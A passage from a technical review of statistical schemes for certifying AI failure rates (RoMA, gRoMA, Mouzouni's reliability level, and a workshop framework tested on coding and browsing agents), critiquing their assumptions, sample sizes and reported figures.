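2. For each variation, the developer records the highest confidence that the agent gives to a wrong answer. Here the only wrong answer is "safe".
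3. A statistical test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, the developer applies the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ for a suitable λ, and tests again. If the scores still fail, RoMA stops without a result.
4. From the mean and standard deviation, the developer calculates what share of the normal curve lies above a confidence threshold, such as 60%.

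In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The 60% threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. About 4% of a normal curve lies beyond that point, and this is the estimated failure rate for that image.

RoMA would not count a wrong answer given with 55% confidence as a failure. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is that low. The renewal agent would therefore have to refer such requests to a clinician, or RoMA would not count some wrong approvals. Levy and Perl use δ for both this confidence threshold and the acceptable failure probability, so an assessor should check which meaning a certificate uses.

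*gRoMA* (2023) extends RoMA by averaging RoMA's estimates over a random sample of inputs from one category, such as unsafe requests. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. This bound does not cover errors in the individual estimates.

### The reliance on a normal curve

RoMA uses the normal curve to estimate failure rates too low to observe directly. It extrapolates from near misses, so it has the same weakness as the extreme value method described earlier. A failure rate of one in a billion puts the threshold six standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is usually only a little more than three above it. The estimate therefore depends on the shape of the curve where there is no data.

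Suppose 1 variation in 10,000 contains a date format that makes the renewal agent approve an unsafe request with great confidence. A sample of 1,000 variations has a 90% chance of including none of these. The sampled scores could then pass the test for normality, and RoMA could give a failure rate of one in a billion, which is 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which can lead to an unsafe system being certified.

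Even if the scores are exactly normally distributed, a sample of 1,000 gives only approximate values for their mean and standard deviation. When the estimate is one in a billion, the upper 95% confidence limit is about four in a billion. RoMA's published algorithm returns the estimate without accounting for this sampling error.

In Levy and Katz's tests on 10,000 images, fewer than 13% had normally distributed scores before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result for 90% of images in one experiment, and the estimated failure rate for those images averaged 1.6%. If the other 10% always failed, the average across all images would be about 11%. That assumption is very pessimistic, but an assessor should ask what happened to the missing cases, as with the photographs that IDx-DR rejected.

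RoMA's requirement that scores be normally distributed is harder to meet for language than for images. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) applied RoMA to two versions of a small language model that labels sentences as positive or negative. When words were replaced with similar ones, the scores were normal for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When typing errors were introduced, the scores were not normal even after the transformation. RoMA still estimated robustness at 94.44% for one version and 93.94% for the other, close to the exact values of 94.61% and 93.84%. This is encouraging, but the method offers no guarantee without normal scores.

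Levy and Perl suggest that developers who run into this problem redefine the range of variations, for instance by testing word substitutions instead of typing errors, and that the certificate flag what it leaves out. But this undermines the first stage of their scheme, in which the authority chooses the range according to how people will use the system, because patients make typing errors whether or not the resulting scores are normally distributed.

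### The comparison with exact counts

Levy and Perl cite agreement within 1% between RoMA and exact calculations as evidence that the tool is accurate enough for safety-critical uses. The comparison comes from Levy and colleagues, who used an algorithm called Exact Count. It divides the space of possible inputs into ever smaller regions until it knows exactly where a network fails. It finished for six small artificial networks:

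| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

The agreement is good, but every network in the comparison failed at least 10% of the time, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about rare failures. An error of one percentage point is harmless when the true rate is 55%, but it is ten million times a limit of one in a billion. RoMA also underestimated the failure rate for four of the six networks, although it is supposed to supply an upper bound.

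Levy and Perl mention the networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, as an example of networks small enough for exact calculation. In the experiments, however, Exact Count reached its 24-hour time limit on all five ACAS Xu tests. RoMA gave an answer for each test in under 16 minutes, but there were no exact results to compare its answers with.

### The braking case study

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in camera images. They adopt aviation's limit of one failure per billion operating hours and divide it among three causes of failure: glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. They weight each cause by how often it occurs. For example, if the lens were scratched in one hour out of 1,000 and nothing else caused failures, the failure rate with a scratched lens could be as high as one per million hours. This is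 a sensible way to turn a general limit into separate engineering targets.

However, the case study contains no measurements. It does not report how many images were tested, whether the scores were normally distributed or how often the system failed. It explains only what would happen if the calculated bound were above or below the limit. Without data, the example cannot validate the method's statistical properties under realistic industrial conditions, although Levy and Perl write that it does. They list certifying a real system as future work.

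They also write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples a limit of one in a billion requires at 99% confidence. They do not give the number. Even if the system never fails, it is

ln(1/0.01) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

The exact binomial test described earlier needs far fewer, about 4.6 × 10⁹. The table shows how the two methods compare at other limits, again with 99% confidence and no failures:

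| Failure rate to rule out | Samples by Hoeffding's inequality | Samples by the exact binomial test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23,026 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.3 trillion | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 billion |

Making the limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many samples with the binomial test but a hundred times as many with Hoeffding's inequality. In one of Levy and Katz's experiments, RoMA processed 10 million image variations in 37 minutes. At that speed, the 4.6 billion images required by the binomial test would take 12 days, and the 2.3 × 10¹⁸ required by Hoeffding's inequality would take 16 million years.

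Collecting the images is even harder than processing them. Both methods require independently chosen images, so 1,000 variations of one photograph do not count as 1,000 samples. A developer would need 4.6 billion different photographs of pedestrians even for the less demanding test.

A simpler method that avoids the normal curve works for less strict limits on the failure rate. The developer chooses images at random, makes one random change to each and counts the failures. The exact binomial bound then applies directly, and 459 images without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1% with 99% confidence. If the sample includes images that the system gets wrong even without a change, the bound also covers ordinary errors. With gRoMA, 459 images would leave an upper bound of at least 7% at the same confidence.

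The units in the case study do not match either, because the limit is a rate per operating hour and RoMA estimates a rate per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If each image had a one-in-a-billion chance of failure and every failure mattered, the system would fail about once every 9,300 hours, more than 100,000 times as often as the limit allows. A real braking system would do better, because it can miss a pedestrian in one image and detect them in the next. But errors in successive images tend to occur together, so the developer would have to test whole braking events, just as the developer of an agent has to test whole episodes.

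### Setting the limit separately from the test

The best part of Levy and Perl's scheme is that they separate the value judgment about how much risk is acceptable from the measurement of that risk, and put the judgment first. This separation does not depend on RoMA. They compare the judgment to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for faster travel.

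A regulator could keep this first stage and replace the second with the exact binomial test on new requests. Another laboratory could then repeat the test against the same limit.

### Mouzouni's reliability level

Mouzouni published the second scheme in February 2026 and revised it in November. It applies to any system that can answer the same question repeatedly, and it doesn't need confidence scores. The evaluator asks each question ten times, groups equivalent answers and ranks them by frequency. Someone then checks whether the most frequent answer is right for each of n calibration questions. The result is a single number, the reliability level:

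(questions whose most frequent answer is right) / (n + 1)

For example, GPT-4.1 has a reliability level of 94.6% on school mathematics problems. With 500 calibration problems, this corresponds to 474 right answers, since 474/501 is 94.6%. The measured accuracy of a majority vote is almost the same, at 474/500, or 94.8%.

Voting makes the system more accurate when it is usually right and less accurate when it is usually wrong. If the renewal agent recognizes a particular unsafe request in 70% of runs, a vote over ten independent runs, with ties broken at random, is right 90% of the time. If the agent recognizes the request in 40% of runs, the vote is right 27% of the time.

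The reliability level also applies only to a product that takes the vote, so it does not cover one whose developer certifies the vote but runs the agent once to save money. On the mathematics test problems, GPT-4.1 was right 93.6% of the time with one attempt and 95.6% with a vote over ten attempts.

### From a lower bound to an estimate

The first version of Mouzouni's paper described the reliability level as a lower bound on future accuracy. The revision instead describes it as an estimate that overstates accuracy in 40 to 47% of calibrations.

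The conformal guarantee holds for a coverage target that the developer chooses before looking at the calibration results. The reliability level is instead the highest target that those results would support, so it rises when the calibration questions happen to be easy. Measured accuracy rises in the same way, so neither is a lower bound.

The revision adds exact lower bounds at 95% confidence. They are between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points below the reliability levels, which range from 66.5% to 96.8%. These are six of the fifteen results:

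| System and questions | Reliability level | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, common misconceptions | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, mathematics | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, mathematics | 95.4% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4.1, programming | 69.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, general knowledge | 66.5% | 63.0% |

The gap is widest for programming, which had only 82 calibration problems.

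If a regulator required 95% accuracy, the first three systems would pass on their reliability levels, but only the first would pass on its lower bound. That result is the least trustworthy, because GPT-4.1 graded its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and Mouzouni's own tests showed that GPT-4.1 approves many wrong answers. None of the results with independent labels has a lower bound that meets the 95% requirement.

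Two other claims changed between the versions:

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled questions needed | 50 to 100 | A few hundred |
| Stopping early when the answers agree | Saves about half the cost | Saves almost nothing |

The first change matters more for certification. If the top answer is right for 47 of 50 questions, the reliability level is 92.2% but the exact lower bound is 85.2%. Mouzouni published the corrections, so an assessor should check which version a developer cites.

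### Answer sets with a warning

Besides the reliability level, the scheme produces sets of answers with a coverage guarantee. GPT-4.1's sets met the 90% coverage target on two of the five benchmarks. On the other three, they contained an acceptable answer only 71 to 84% of the time, mostly because the model sometimes produced no acceptable answer in any of its attempts.

The revision deals with this by adding a "none of the answers above" option. A set now counts as successful if it contains an acceptable answer, or if it contains this option and the model never produced an acceptable answer. By this measure, the success rate on the three harder benchmarks is 96 to 98%.

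But the option appears in 72 to 90% of the sets on those benchmarks, including every set where all ten attempts agreed. If the renewal agent referred every request with this warning to a clinician, it would decide few requests by itself. The guarantee is valid, but Mouzouni acknowledges that the warning is little help in telling whether a particular answer is wrong.

### Single questions and whole episodes

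The title of Mouzouni's paper refers to AI agents, but the experiments use only single questions, such as mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks. None of the systems used tools or carried out a task over several steps. Mouzouni leaves both to future work.

To extend the scheme to the renewal agent, the developer would first have to decide when two episodes count as the same answer. Two runs might both approve a request even though only one checked the patient's identity. All ten runs would also have to finish before the agent acted, or the pharmacy could receive ten prescriptions.

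Mouzouni recommends recalibrating on questions from the system's field of use, because public benchmarks may be contaminated. In high-stakes settings, Mouzouni advises treating the reliability level as one input to the decision and "never as sole evidence of safety".

### A workshop framework tested on agents

A third proposal, *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, does test agents. Zhang and Kang presented it at a 2026 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They compare several ways of bounding an agent's failure rate, using Claude Code on 1,200 programming problems and ChatGPT-Agent on web browsing tasks. They counted a programming attempt as unsafe if the code failed to compile, caused an error or used a forbidden function, and a browsing attempt as unsafe if, for example, the agent leaked sensitive information or visited an unauthorized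 site.

Claude Code's attempts were unsafe 14.2% of the time, and ChatGPT-Agent's 8.9%. For Claude Code, the reported upper bounds at 95% confidence were 17.1% with Hoeffding's inequality and 15.4% with a conformal method. Zhang and Kang conclude that conformal methods give tighter bounds.

The reported figures do not follow from the published formulas. With 1,200 problems, the published version of Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9 percentage points to the measured rate, which gives 18.1%. The conformal method uses the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, where a safe attempt scores 0 and an unsafe one scores 1. Since more than 5% of attempts were unsafe, that percentile is 1, and the "bound" on the risk is 100%. The exact binomial bound would be about 15.9%.

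In its check of the bounds, the paper also reports that the Hoeffding bound held in 95.4% of 20 trials, but a share of 20 trials can only be a multiple of 5%. An assessor should ask for the raw counts before relying on any of these bounds.

### Both schemes against the five premises

The table applies the five premises behind any coverage guarantee to the two main schemes.

| Premise | Levy and Perl's scheme with RoMA | Mouzouni's reliability level |
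|---|---|---|
| The theorem is valid | Hoeffding's inequality is valid, but it does not cover errors from the assumed normal curve | The conformal theorem is valid, but it does not make the reliability level a lower bound; the revision adds an exact bound |
| Its assumptions hold for the agent | Doubtful for text, because scores were not normal with typing errors | Untested, because the experiments used single questions from public benchmarks |
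| It bounds what the regulator cares about | Only partly: it measures how often small changes spoil a right answer, per input instead of per episode or hour | Only partly: it measures the accuracy of a vote and treats dangerous and harmless errors alike |
| The bound is tight enough | Not for one in a billion; a limit of 1% is feasible, preferably with a direct count | Lower bounds range from 61.4% to 95.3%, which is too low for many medical uses |
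| The bound stays true in use | The developer must test again after a material update or a change in the kinds of input | The developer must recalibrate after a model update or a change in the kinds of question |
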